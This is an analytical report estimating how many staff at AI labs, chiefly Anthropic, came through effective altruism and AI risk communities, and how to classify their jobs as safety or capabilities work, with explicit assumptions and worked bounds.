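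### OpenAI's founding, the 2017 grant and early safety hires

OpenAI's founders knew the literature on AI risk. Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter in 2014, the year before OpenAI launched. In February 2023 Altman posted that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in highly capable AI, helped DeepMind raise money and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. No other statement from the head of a frontier lab gives the AI risk community so much credit. But Altman was also teasing a man who wanted the labs to stop, and he was writing about OpenAI's founding rather than its staff.

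In the forum argument about DeepMind, one outsider guessed that the movement had made OpenAI's founding perhaps 5% more likely, and another said over 50%. Neither explained how they had reached the figure. The second also thought that money from Open Philanthropy had helped start OpenAI, but Open Philanthropy made its $30 million grant in March 2017, more than a year after OpenAI launched in December 2015.

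The grant brought the two organisations closer. It was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers pledged at its launch, but about 23% of the $130.5 million that the company says it received in donations. According to *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025), Karnofsky, who by then ran Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. Nobody appears to have traced a particular hire to the grant.

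Two of OpenAI's early safety researchers, Dario Amodei, who joined in 2016, and Paul Christiano, who joined the next year, had advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and had lived in a group house with Karnofsky. Amodei had previously worked on machine learning at Baidu and Google, so he would very probably have reached a frontier lab anyway. There is a stronger case that Amanda Askell would not have joined a lab without effective altruism. She arrived in 2018 with a doctorate in philosophy and a thesis on how ethics should handle infinite amounts of value. Few philosophers were moving into AI then, and the movement was one of the few places where people urged them to. This is an inference from dates and subjects, not something she has said.

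Hao (2025) describes a larger flow of people in *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of *Empire of AI*. She writes that many members of OpenAI's "Safety clan", the faction most worried about catastrophe, were early followers of effective altruism. After the Amodeis and their colleagues left to found Anthropic, people from the growing AI safety community joined the new company and also replenished the Safety clan at OpenAI. People on online forums encouraged others to take jobs at the major labs, particularly OpenAI and DeepMind, which they thought needed more safety watchdogs.

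Hao interviewed many current and former OpenAI employees, so her account of the sequence is good evidence that the communities were a recruitment channel, but she doesn't estimate how many people came through it. She also notes that funding for AI safety research passed $100 million a year in 2021 and 2022, more than double the average of the previous seven years, and that some people came for the money. Those people would be included in a count of staff recruited through the communities, but not in a count of committed effective altruists.

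### Anthropic's founders and its hires from Open Philanthropy

At least four of Anthropic's seven founders have publicly tied themselves to effective altruism at some point. The evidence is pledges by Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, Daniela Amodei's wedding website, and a 2019 blog post by Ben Mann, found by Transformer, titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". All seven have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, but rich people with no interest in the movement make similar promises.

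The company has since hired two prominent people from Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky joined in January 2025 as a "member of technical staff" to work on the company's policy for managing the risks of its models. Mathews and Goldman report that he had once been Dario Amodei's roommate and had married Daniela. He clearly passes the identity test. The channel test is harder to apply because he met the company's leaders through the circle of friends, funders and advisers in which he built his career, and his family ties alone might have got him the job.

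Joe Carlsmith left the funder later that year, after almost seven years there, to help design Claude's character. When he announced the move, he wrote that AI has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. Someone with those views might never have considered joining a lab without spending years among people who debated whether to, so he is a plausible counterfactual recruit. Advisers' and training programmes' records may miss senior hires like him and Karnofsky, who came from effective altruist organisations and didn't need a job board or a fellowship.

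Mathews and Goldman's article also reports that Anthropic hired Niki Parmar around the time it hired Karnofsky. Parmar had helped invent the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, and came by way of Google and two start-ups. The article mentions no link between her and effective altruism. The headline is about Karnofsky, and Parmar gets a couple of paragraphs. A researcher who collected cases from headlines would have missed her and recorded one community recruit out of one hire, instead of one out of two.

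### What Anthropic's interviewers ask

All candidates at Anthropic have a culture interview, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the shares fell to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee said interviewers work from suggestions, not a full script. Interviewers also ask about a moral quandary the candidate has faced. Two former employees said the share-price question was not asked in the past, although posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, show that candidates were asked it in 2025.

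These questions test agreement with the company's mission, which is different from membership of a community. Someone who has spent years on LessWrong will have thought about them already, but so may someone with strong views about duty who has never heard of the site. Candidates can also prepare, and some pay thousands of dollars for coaching and mock interviews before they apply to AI companies.

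Even if a company strongly prefers members of these communities, they will be a small share of its recruits if few of them apply. For example, if 2% of applicants came from these communities and were three times as likely as others to pass the interview, they would make up 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.98), or about 6%, of those who pass. Some members will never apply to Anthropic, because much of the fiercest opposition to it comes from effective altruists who think it should not be building frontier models.

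Dario Amodei seems to doubt that the interview is enough. An anonymous source told Axios that Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. One such source is weak evidence, but the remark fits the company's growth from 940 to 5,300 people in 21 months.

### Statements that put a quantity on staff

Journalists and insiders have made several statements about how many lab employees belong to these communities. Most concern Anthropic. The table lists them roughly by date.

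| Statement | Who made it, and when | Basis | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Many" of Anthropic's early hires were effective altruists | Roose (2023), in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* | several weeks of reporting inside the company, which invited him | good for early staff |
| "Most" of Anthropic's staff and "much" of OpenAI's are or were effective altruists | a forum commenter, apparently in 2023 | none given | very low |
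| Effective altruism is "not a theme of the organization" | Askell, to *Wired*, 2025 | early Anthropic employee, speaking in public about her employer | shows that there are some, since she says she has met them |
| Anthropic is "vastly more EA-flavored" than almost any other large company | an Anthropic employee, on the EA Forum, 2025 | own experience, as an effective altruist | good as a comparison, weak as a number |
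| "Many" in OpenAI's Safety clan were early effective altruists | Hao, 2025 | interviews with staff | good for one faction in its early years |
| "A lot" of Anthropic employees are socially part of the AI safety community | Karnofsky, early 2026, as quoted by Transformer | senior employee who knows the community well | good, but covers friendships and not recruitment |
| "Dozens, if not hundreds" of Anthropic employees have signed the pledge | Transformer, March 2026 | reporter's inference | low |

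The list has no comparable statement about Google DeepMind. The nearest is Roose's remark that all the major labs and safety organisations show some trace of the movement's influence, and that many have believers on staff. This is too general to indicate how many effective altruists work at any one lab.

Converting a word like "most" into a number requires knowing the date of the claim. Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023 and about 300 at the end, so the forum commenter was claiming at least 43 effective altruists if the comment described the start of the year, or at least 151 if it described the end. Roose's figure of 160 employees is easier to use because it is dated to July 2023. If "many" of the early hires meant a third of the company, that was about 53 people, and if it meant two thirds, about 107. His article doesn't show which is closer.

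Askell and the employee who answered on the forum could both be right, though they seem to disagree. If Anthropic had 1,000 staff when they spoke and 100 were effective altruists, that share would be far higher than at almost any other large company. Yet a randomly chosen team of eight would have a 43% chance of including no effective altruists, and Askell could fairly say that the movement was not a theme at the company. The forum employee would have a different impression, because people who go to the same conferences and parties get to know each other. Someone who knows 40 such colleagues can truthfully say "many" whether the total is 50 or 400.

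Askell and the employee also both had reasons to choose their words carefully. Askell was talking to a journalist about a movement with a poor reputation, while the employee was writing for effective altruists who felt that the company had disowned them. The employee called the published quotes misleading in isolation, but also defended colleagues who have to talk to reporters looking for damaging remarks. The employee is more credible for having criticised Anthropic's public line and conceded that the company is far less tied to the movement than the movement's own organisations are.

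### Why these accounts overstate the number

Reporters write about founders, early staff and public figures, who are the people most likely to have come through these communities. This skews press accounts more as a company grows. Even if all 160 people at Anthropic in July 2023 had been recruited through these communities and had stayed, they would have been 3% of its staff in September 2026. Many later hires may also have been recruited this way, but Roose's reporting cannot show that.

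Critics also count ties that don't involve employees. The forum post that criticised Daniela Amodei's remarks to *Wired* lists nine links between Anthropic and effective altruism, including the company's early investors, the members of a trust with some control over it, and the wording of one of its stated values. Only one item concerns staff in general, an unquantified claim that many early and senior employees identify as effective altruists or used to work for the movement's organisations.

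Some writers generalize from one person to the whole company. Orlowski (2026), in *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots*, treats the reaction to a newspaper profile of Askell as exposing the movement's hidden influence on how people see AI. Askell has unusual influence over how Claude behaves, so she matters to an argument about the company's ideas, but she is only one employee in a headcount.

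Anthropic's rivals also have an interest in its links with effective altruism, which were the subject they most wanted to gossip about when Roose was reporting on the company. Roose saw staff wearing clothes from the movement's conferences and heard them use its jargon. Both suggest real contact with the community but can mislead a visitor. By 2023, as Hao describes, terms such as "x-risk" had spread through the industry, so an engineer could have learned them at work.

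Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Roose that many people had arrived thinking AI was important but doubting the long-term dangers, and had become concerned when they saw how fast the systems were improving. To a reporter who met them a year later, they would sound like recruits from effective altruism or AI risk communities, although they had changed their minds at work. They therefore fail the channel test, and they also fail the influence test if it requires the influence to come before the hire.

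### Why they understate it

Counting people by what they call themselves has been harder since November 2022, when the crypto exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was effective altruism's most famous donor and later went to prison for fraud. FTX had invested $500 million in Anthropic. According to Hao, effective altruism fell out of fashion in the technology industry as quickly as it had caught on, and many people disaffiliated but kept the friendships, values and vocabulary. Eight months after the collapse, Roose found that Anthropic and many of its employees had distanced themselves from the movement.

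OpenAI's staff had a second reason to drop the effective altruist label. The board fired Altman on November 17, 2023, and he returned within days. Two of the four directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, and many people in the industry blamed the movement. Nanda has argued that they were wrong, since the board had accused Altman of dishonesty and the vote needed Adam D'Angelo, a director with no known tie to the movement. What people believed matters more for a count of staff than the board's true motive, because an OpenAI employee who identified as an effective altruist the following month risked sounding like a supporter of the firing.

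More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The company could have employed more effective altruists than the few dozen people who didn't sign. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed the letter after voting to fire Altman. Employees also stood to lose a planned sale of their shares, which gave them a good reason to sign whatever they thought about AI risk.

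Four Anthropic founders have a public tie to the movement, but Dario and Daniela Amodei told Roose that they rejected the label, although they sympathised with some of the ideas. A count by current label would therefore find at most two. Daniela Amodei later compared her position to sharing some of a political ideology without belonging to a party. The seven founders are too few, and under too much scrutiny, for their answers to be used to correct a count of the rest of the staff. Junior employees attract less attention from reporters but are also less able to withstand bad press.

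Part of the decline in the effective altruist label reflects a real change in how people enter AI safety. Asya thinks that many more of the people now doing useful work in the field came to it through effective altruism before 2023 than since, and that newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly. A student who joined a university AI safety group in 2024, took a MATS place and was hired by Anthropic may never have called themselves an effective altruist. The channel test would count that student but a press tally of effective altruists would not, and the tally would miss more people each year as such newcomers replaced the founders' generation.

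## Dividing recruits between capabilities and safety roles

Most accounts of lab hiring name the company but not the job, although whether a recruit strengthens the case for or against these communities depends on the job. Titles seldom help, since many researchers and engineers share the same one. Dividing recruits between capabilities, safety and other roles therefore requires a rule, and the obvious rules can classify the same person differently.

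### Four rules for one job

A coder, the person who assigns each job to a category, could classify it by the employee's team, main output, use of time or stated purpose. The team is the easiest to find, since LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements often give it. To judge the main output, the coder has to list what the job produced over a year or so and find out what the lab did with it. Outsiders can rarely learn how an employee divides their week. Employees explain their purposes in interviews, blog posts and surveys, usually in a way that reflects well on them.

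A hypothetical engineer joined a lab's alignment team because she feared an AI catastrophe. She spends half her time tuning the lab's next commercial model to make it more helpful to customers, 30% researching how people can check answers too difficult for them, and 20% testing whether the model would help someone plan an attack.

| Rule | Evidence | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Team | she belongs to the alignment team | safety |
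| Main output | a more useful commercial model | capabilities |
| Time spent | half on the product, half on safety | a tie |
| Stated purpose | she wants to prevent a catastrophe | safety |

Both definitions depend on what a job mainly produces, so the coder should use the main output to choose the category and record the other three for comparison. A workable procedure has six steps.

1. Pick a date and code the post that the person held then.
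2. Put sales, law, recruiting and product support under other roles.
3. For each remaining job, ask whether its main output made models more powerful or efficient, and whether it made them less dangerous.
4. Code the job as capabilities if only the first answer is yes, as safety if only the second is, as disputed if both are, and as other if neither is.
5. Have another person code the same jobs independently, and report how often the two disagree.
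6. Publish the totals twice, with the disputed jobs first under safety and then under capabilities.

Step 1 has a precedent in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026), a study of how AI workers move between companies. It labels positions rather than people, so a worker's category can change during a career. Step 3 resembles a test in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) of whether a piece of research improves the balance between safety and general capabilities. A method that raises both together leaves the balance unchanged, and its effect on overall safety is harder to judge.

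### Five kinds of work that are hard to code

The table applies the procedure to five kinds of technical work.

| Work | Usual team | By main output | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | capabilities | capabilities | the job is to remove dangerous biology from the training data |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | either | disputed | the research serves only to catch errors that raters miss |
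| Interpretability | safety | safety | product engineers use the findings to improve the model |
| Evaluations | either | depends on the test | the training team uses the scores to decide what to improve |
| Inference engineering | infrastructure | capabilities | the job is to make safety monitors cheap enough to run |

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the hardest technique to classify as safety or capabilities work. People rate a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they prefer. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, point out that researchers first developed RLHF as a safety technique but that it also makes models more helpful. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that the three labs published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to the one category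 that fitted best. Improving human feedback accounted for 31 papers, interpretability for 19 and safety evaluations for nine. A coder who regarded human feedback as capabilities work would count 49 safety papers instead of 80. Delaney and colleagues say that no clear boundary separates safety research from capabilities research.

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers can't study harder alignment problems until they have tried the basic solutions, and that companies would have adopted RLHF eventually. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that RLHF had made ChatGPT a success, and that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano first thought this far too high. When Habryka explained that he was comparing it with total AI investment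 of $200 billion to $500 billion, Christiano said he could probably accept an increase of 2% to 5%. He guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, and that his own work at OpenAI had brought it forward by perhaps a few days.

All these figures are guesses by people with a stake in the argument. But even RLHF's defender accepts that it sped up capabilities somewhat, and warns against assuming that progress on it is progress on alignment. "Disputed" is therefore the right code for an RLHF job unless the coder knows what the person worked on.

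Interpretability jobs are easier to classify. Most are safety roles, because their main output so far has been knowledge about models. According to *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, techniques for inspecting models can also help engineers turn them into products. In a forum exchange, a defender of interpretability replied that it had contributed little to capabilities so far. The transformer, for example, came from thinking about how to spread computation across many chips, not from a detailed understanding of what individual parts of a network do. The defender expected interpretability to produce some capabilities insights once it worked better, but fewer than direct capabilities work would.

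Whether an evaluation job counts as safety or capabilities work depends on the purpose of the test. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon informs the decision to release it, while a test of programming skill shows the training team where the model is weak. The same engineer may build both in a month. Inference engineers make a trained model answer faster and more cheaply, which counts as capabilities work because the definition includes efficiency. Someone who classified staff by team might put these engineers under infrastructure, and so under other roles.

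Some recruits' jobs fit none of these descriptions. For example, Carlsmith's work on Claude's character shapes how a commercial product behaves with customers and may also affect whether a more powerful successor behaves safely, so it is best coded as disputed.

The classification rule can greatly change how many recruits count as safety staff. Suppose a lab has 100 technical recruits, all worried about AI risk: 20 in pretraining, 15 in RLHF, 25 in interpretability, 20 testing for dangerous abilities and 20 in inference. Classifying them by stated purpose puts all 100 in safety. Classifying them by main output puts 45 in safety and 40 in capabilities, with 15 in dispute. Classifying them by team puts 60 in safety if the RLHF staff sit with the alignment researchers, and 45 if they sit with the product engineers.

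Published papers are a poor substitute for information about jobs. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) classifies 255 of 1,272 company papers on generative AI, or 20%, as work on safety and reliability. By McAleese's count, safety staff made up less than 1% of OpenAI's employees in late 2025. The paper defines safety work much more broadly than he did, but companies also have more reason to publish safety findings than training methods that a competitor could copy. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally did not publish its capabilities research. Someone using papers to classify Anthropic's staff would find most of its interpretability researchers but hardly any of its pretraining staff.

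### GPT-3 and the scaling laws

The longest-running argument about capabilities work by people worried about AI risk is over GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. Dario Amodei led OpenAI's safety team before he became the company's vice president of research. In 2017 one of his teams began training AI systems on human preferences, starting with a simulated figure that learned to do backflips. He wanted to try the method on language, but the language models of the time were too weak. In 2019 he told Hao that the team needed a model strong enough for people to have a meaningful conversation with it about human values. The push for larger models therefore came partly from a safety project.

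The team also worked out scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves as it gets more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Four of Anthropic's seven founders were among those who published the laws in January 2020. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* credits members of its founding team with this work and with leading the effort to train GPT-3, which the laws helped justify. Hao reports that many of OpenAI's researchers doubted the plan and that some preferred to scale up gradually. Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when doctoral students at leading universities considered ten chips a luxury. He argued that OpenAI should build the model as fast as possible but not release it immediately.

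OpenAI opened access to GPT-3 in June 2020. Critics argue that the people who scaled it up did what they themselves feared. By Hao's account, GPT-3 led DeepMind to put more resources into large language models and prompted researchers at Google and Meta to ask for the same, though their managers were slow to agree. The published papers showed competitors how to proceed. One critic on the EA Forum guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles. The critic thinks anyone who publishes a recipe for more powerful models is acting as a capabilities researcher, whatever their reasons.

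Amodei has described the group's bet as "scaling plus safety", in an interview quoted by Matuschak, in *Anthropic AI*. Its defenders make three main arguments:

- Somebody would have scaled up language models anyway, and it was better for people who took the risks seriously to be in front.
- Safety researchers need powerful models to study. Some defenders add that GPT-3 gave them several more years with systems resembling the dangerous ones.
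- Waiting would have created a "hardware overhang", in which chips kept improving while models did not, so that progress would have been more abrupt when somebody finally caught up. Christiano thinks the benefit of avoiding this was probably larger than that of the extra safety work a slower pace would have allowed.

Critics answer that Google invented the transformer but held back until ChatGPT appeared, and that Hao found no company or investor spending comparable sums on scaling before then. They add that the race increased demand for chips and so sped up their development, which weakens the overhang argument. The plan to delay release also failed, since OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3 within months. Google's caution is good evidence that GPT-3 would have come later without this group, but it doesn't show how much later, and the estimate of a few years is one opponent's guess.

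A coder can classify the jobs without settling this argument. Most people who built GPT-3 had capabilities roles, because the main output was a much more powerful model. A defender can accept that and still maintain that the work made the world safer. Coding by stated purpose would move many of the people who built GPT-3 into safety and hide what the critics object to. Forum users have had a similar argument over whether it is misleading to describe Anthropic's founders as the former leaders of OpenAI's safety work. One user pointed to Amodei's leadership of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and another to a well-known AI safety paper he co-wrote.

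The argument that somebody else would have done the work also affects the counterfactual test. If it excuses the harm, it must also reduce the credit for safety work. Habryka complained that defenders of RLHF had told him both that their work was making a difference and that others would have done it anyway. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters even if it would have happened eventually, which applies to benefits and harms alike.

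GPT-3 is weaker evidence about recruitment. It shows that people who shared these communities' fears did important capabilities work, but Amodei, for one, would very probably have reached a frontier lab anyway. A critic blaming a student group or job board for GPT-3 would have to trace a member of the team to that group or board.

### A lower bound that needs no individual records

Even without knowing anyone's job, an outsider who knows two totals can sometimes show that some recruits work outside safety. Let *R* be the number of recruits at a lab and *S* the number of people in safety posts. No more than *S* recruits can hold safety posts, because there are only *S* of them. The rest must do something else:

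recruits outside safety ≥ *R* − *S*

If a lab has 400 recruits and 150 safety posts, at least 250 recruits work outside safety. The number is exactly 250 if recruits hold every safety post. If they hold only half of the posts, 75 work in safety and 325 elsewhere.

The 250 include lawyers, recruiters, policy staff, salespeople and others who aren't capabilities researchers, and the two totals don't show how many. An outsider who also knows how many recruits have technical jobs can make a closer estimate by subtracting the number of technical safety posts. With 300 technical recruits and 120 technical safety posts, at least 180 recruits do technical work outside safety. Some of those 180 may not work on capabilities either, such as engineers who maintain the billing system.

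The bound is useless when *R* is smaller than *S*. With 100 recruits and 150 safety posts, the formula gives −50, and anywhere from none to all of the recruits could work on safety. The only published head count of people at Anthropic with a tie to effective altruism has this problem. It consists of nearly 30 conference registrants, fewer than the 40 technical safety researchers McAleese had already counted there.

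The definition of a safety post matters as much as the number of recruits. The next table uses the 150 posts and the narrowest (40) and widest (330) safety counts for the hypothetical lab of 3,000 employees.

| Recruits | 40 safety posts | 150 safety posts | 330 safety posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | at least 60 outside safety | no information | no information |
| 200 | at least 160 | at least 50 | no information |
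| 400 | at least 360 | at least 250 | at least 70 |

To get a lower bound, the outsider should use the lowest defensible number of recruits and the highest defensible number of safety posts. Counting everyone who has read *Superintelligence* as a recruit and only full-time alignment researchers as safety staff, as critics may be tempted to do, would put hundreds of people outside safety at almost any large lab. Both totals must also come from the same date and count people, not full-time equivalents. Four researchers who each spend a quarter of their time on safety amount to one full-time post, but all four could be recruits.

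### Moves between safety and capabilities

A recruit's job classification may be out of date a year later. No lab or outside researcher appears to have published a count of staff who moved between safety and capabilities work. The available counts cover people who left safety teams, mostly at OpenAI.

Howie Lempel compiled the earliest of these counts from public information such as LinkedIn profiles, after Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI. Of the seven people on OpenAI's main alignment team at the time of the split, four still worked at the company and none had gone to Anthropic. He listed 13 others who had. Four had run or done safety work, three had worked on GPT-3 or the scaling laws, and three had worked on policy. Dario Amodei fits more than one group, and Lempel gave no main job for the remaining three. Classifying them all as safety staff because they had left over safety would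 therefore be wrong for several. Lempel warned readers not to rely heavily on his list, which he had written for private use.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, gave the best-known estimate. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of AI as capable as humans, and that about 16 remained by August. Goldman names ten who had left, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team. Kokotajlo had become a critic of the company, but he knew the people involved, and his starting figure matches McAleese's 2022 count, made from outside, of 30 safety staff.

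These 14 or so departures were not moves into capabilities. Leike and John Schulman, another of the ten, both went to Anthropic, so the total for the three labs fell by less than OpenAI's. According to Kokotajlo, some of those who stayed moved to other teams where they could continue similar projects. Anyone classifying staff by team name would have recorded them as leaving safety, even though their work had barely changed.

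OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff several times since then. Fortune (2024) reported in October that the company was disbanding its AGI Readiness team and moving the staff to other teams. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, OpenAI put its safety teams under a new vice president of research and safety in July 2026, the second time in less than two years that safety had come under a research leader. The following month the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shut down its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and split the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, and said that its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety.

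Coding the Preparedness staff by team would give two answers, depending on whom the coder believed, though their main output may have been the same in June and September. Dismissals change the count more simply. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Unless OpenAI filled their posts, its safety headcount and the *S* in the bound each fell by three.

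People move between safety and capabilities roles in both directions. Amodei went from leading a safety team to overseeing GPT-3, and Lempel thought that Sam McCandlish had held a fellowship on the safety team before he built the team that studied scaling. In the other direction, Sutskever directed the scaling of OpenAI's models before he co-led Superalignment. Sometimes people change roles because their project does. Christiano recalls that members of his RLHF team began applying their results to OpenAI's products and eventually became a separate team. Geoffrey Irving would count as safety staff both at OpenAI and at DeepMind, where he moved in 2019, but by Hao's account he brought with him a memo arguing for larger language models, which is capabilities work.

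Some effective altruists defend capabilities jobs as training, arguing that a few years of engineering at a lab make someone a better safety researcher later. This defence depends on how many people make the switch. In a forum discussion of the argument, one user wanted to know how many people took this route and how many of them reached safety work, and suspected that most did not, but nobody in the discussion had a figure. The closest substitute is MATS's records of its alumni's jobs, but these cover a single date and leave out earlier jobs.

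Even a low rate of movement between roles can change the split within a few years. Suppose 100 recruits all start in safety roles, and each year 10% of those in safety move to capabilities while 2% of those in capabilities move back. After three years, about 73 would be in safety and 27 in capabilities. These rates are invented, and the real ones could be lower or could favour safety.

LinkedIn career histories could supply rates of movement between safety and capabilities roles, but the existing method would miss most of the relevant moves. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* counts a move only when someone changes to a company with a different ultimate owner. It would record a researcher who moved from OpenAI's alignment team to Anthropic, but not one who moved to OpenAI's pretraining team. Its labels also distinguish AI-related positions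 from others, but not safety from capabilities. Counting internal moves would require coding each post by its main output, and many people's profiles list nothing more specific than "member of technical staff" for their whole time at a lab.

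## Combining the evidence into an estimate for each lab

An estimate for one lab has to combine a headcount from a securities filing, a conference list, employees' remarks and some guesswork. Because this evidence varies so much in quality, the result can only be a range. Each input below has one of three labels, so that readers can tell counts from guesses. A measured input is a count. A reported input is a statement by somebody in a position to know, such as an employee who says that "many" colleagues are effective altruists. An assumed input is a number that the estimator picks because the calculation needs one.

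### The steps

1. Choose one of the four tests and one date, and find the headcount for that date.
2. Take a lower bound from a list of people with a known tie to the communities, leaving out anyone who probably joined the list for another reason.
3. Set an upper limit from what insiders have said or what the company has disclosed.
4. Narrow the gap with the survey conversion, if a survey gives the share of community members who work at the lab. Otherwise, make explicit assumptions about hiring.
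5. Subtract the number of safety posts to find how many recruits must work outside safety, then divide the rest as far as the evidence allows.

The identity test suits the evidence best because conference lists, pledges and insiders' remarks mostly concern who belongs to the communities. Nobody has published enough data to apply the channel or counterfactual test to a whole lab. In every range below, "recruit" therefore means an employee who passes the identity test.

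### Anthropic's lower bound and upper limit

The best date for the Anthropic estimate is September 30, 2026, when the company had 5,300 employees (measured). *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) gave the same number in late November.

The lower bound comes from the nearly 30 employees Transformer found on a San Francisco conference list in February (measured). Excluding the three recruiters leaves about 25 people, or 0.5% of the September staff if none had left. Adding well-known people such as Karnofsky and Carlsmith would raise the number only slightly, and they may already have been on the list.

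Campaign finance records might provide a longer list, because they include donors' employers. Transformer used them to find that Anthropic staff had given $401,250 to campaigns supporting four politicians, including Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, who back AI safety regulation. But it didn't publish the number of donors, and a donor can support regulation without belonging to any of these communities.

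Karnofsky's "a lot" and the forum employee's "many" set no upper limit, but one can be estimated from a disclosure about Anthropic's equity donation programme, in which employees pledge shares to charity and the company adds more. According to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, about half of Anthropic's staff take part (measured). The company gives three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer staff, a match few effective altruists would turn down. If nearly all of the effective altruists at Anthropic take part (assumed), there are at most about 2,650 of them.

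That number is a limit, not an estimate, since the match is just as attractive to people who give to a church or their old school. It also works less well for rationalists, who may have no particular interest in charity.

### How hiring diluted the early staff

A range of 25 to 2,650 is too wide to settle any argument. The survey conversion can't narrow it because no published survey reports what share of effective altruists or LessWrong readers work at Anthropic. The alternative is to make separate assumptions about early staff and later hires.

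Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* put Anthropic's headcount at 300 in December 2023 (measured). Suppose that half of those people were recruited through effective altruism and AI risk communities, that all 300 stayed, and that a tenth of everyone hired afterwards was recruited the same way (all assumed). At 3,000 employees, the company would have had 420 such recruits, 150 early and 270 later. That is 14% of the staff, down from 50%, even though the number of recruits had nearly tripled. At 5,300 employees, there would be 650 recruits, or 12%.

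Reporters have described "many" or "most" of the early staff as coming from effective altruism or the AI safety community, which gives some support to the assumption of one half. There is almost no support for the assumption of one tenth. The table gives estimates for the 5,300 employees in September 2026 under different values of both assumptions.

| Recruits among the 300 staff of December 2023 | 1% of later hires | 5% of later hires | 10% of later hires | 20% of later hires |
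|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 125 (2%) | 325 (6%) | 575 (11%) | 1,075 (20%) |
| 50% | 200 (4%) | 400 (8%) | 650 (12%) | 1,150 (22%) |
| 75% | 275 (5%) | 475 (9%) | 725 (14%) | 1,225 (23%) |

The estimate depends far more on the share among later hires than on the share among early staff. One extra percentage point adds 50 people among later hires and three among early staff. Even if a third of the 300 early staff had left, the estimate would fall only from 650 to about 610. Much of the press coverage is about how many of Anthropic's first employees were effective altruists, but that number has little effect on an estimate for the company today.

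The conference list can't settle the share among later hires, because nobody knows what fraction of Anthropic's recruits registered.

The number of effective altruists available to hire is more informative. At 20%, Anthropic would have hired 1,000 people through these communities in under three years. In the 2019 EA Survey, 8.5% of those asked had at least three years of work or graduate study in machine learning. If the movement has 20,000 people, the low end of Singer's "tens of thousands", about 1,700 of them have that experience, and Anthropic would have hired the equivalent of more than half of that group. The comparison is loose, because the company also hires lawyers and salespeople, rationalists add to the pool of candidates, and the movement could be several times larger. Still, the 20% column looks unlikely.

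Other evidence also favours a low share. Asya thinks that newcomers to AI safety are now less likely to arrive through effective altruism. The headline of Nolan's article on the company's culture mentions effective altruists alongside "IPO hopefuls", which is consistent with effective altruists having become a minority there but doesn't show how small a minority. Leaving out the 20% column gives a working range of 125 to 725 recruits, or 2% to 14% of the staff.

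One survey question asking effective altruists where they work could narrow this estimate. A representative survey of 2,000 out of 20,000 effective altruists should find about 65 Anthropic staff if the total is 650, and about 13 if it is 125. But the organisers would also need a better estimate of the movement's size, because a total of 650 out of 90,000 would yield about 14 Anthropic staff in the survey, nearly the same as 125 out of 20,000.

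### Outside estimates of who will give

Others have tried to estimate how much money the same group would give away, which required assumptions about the people in it.

In early 2025, when Anthropic was reportedly raising money at a $60 billion valuation, a forum user made what they considered a conservative guess at how much its staff would donate. They assumed that founders and employees owned 30% of the company, that half of those shares had vested (become theirs to keep), and that 20% of employees would donate 20% of their shares within four years. That came to $90 million a year, or $360 million a year if the company matched every share three to one. Someone replied that these donation rates were very optimistic and that the total would depend mostly on the founders.

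The guess for participation now looks too low. About half of the staff take part in the programme, and Canelakes cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock. But most of that money has not yet reached charities. Pollard reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Staff may also hold the money in donor-advised funds, which let donors recommend grants later and have no deadline for paying out.

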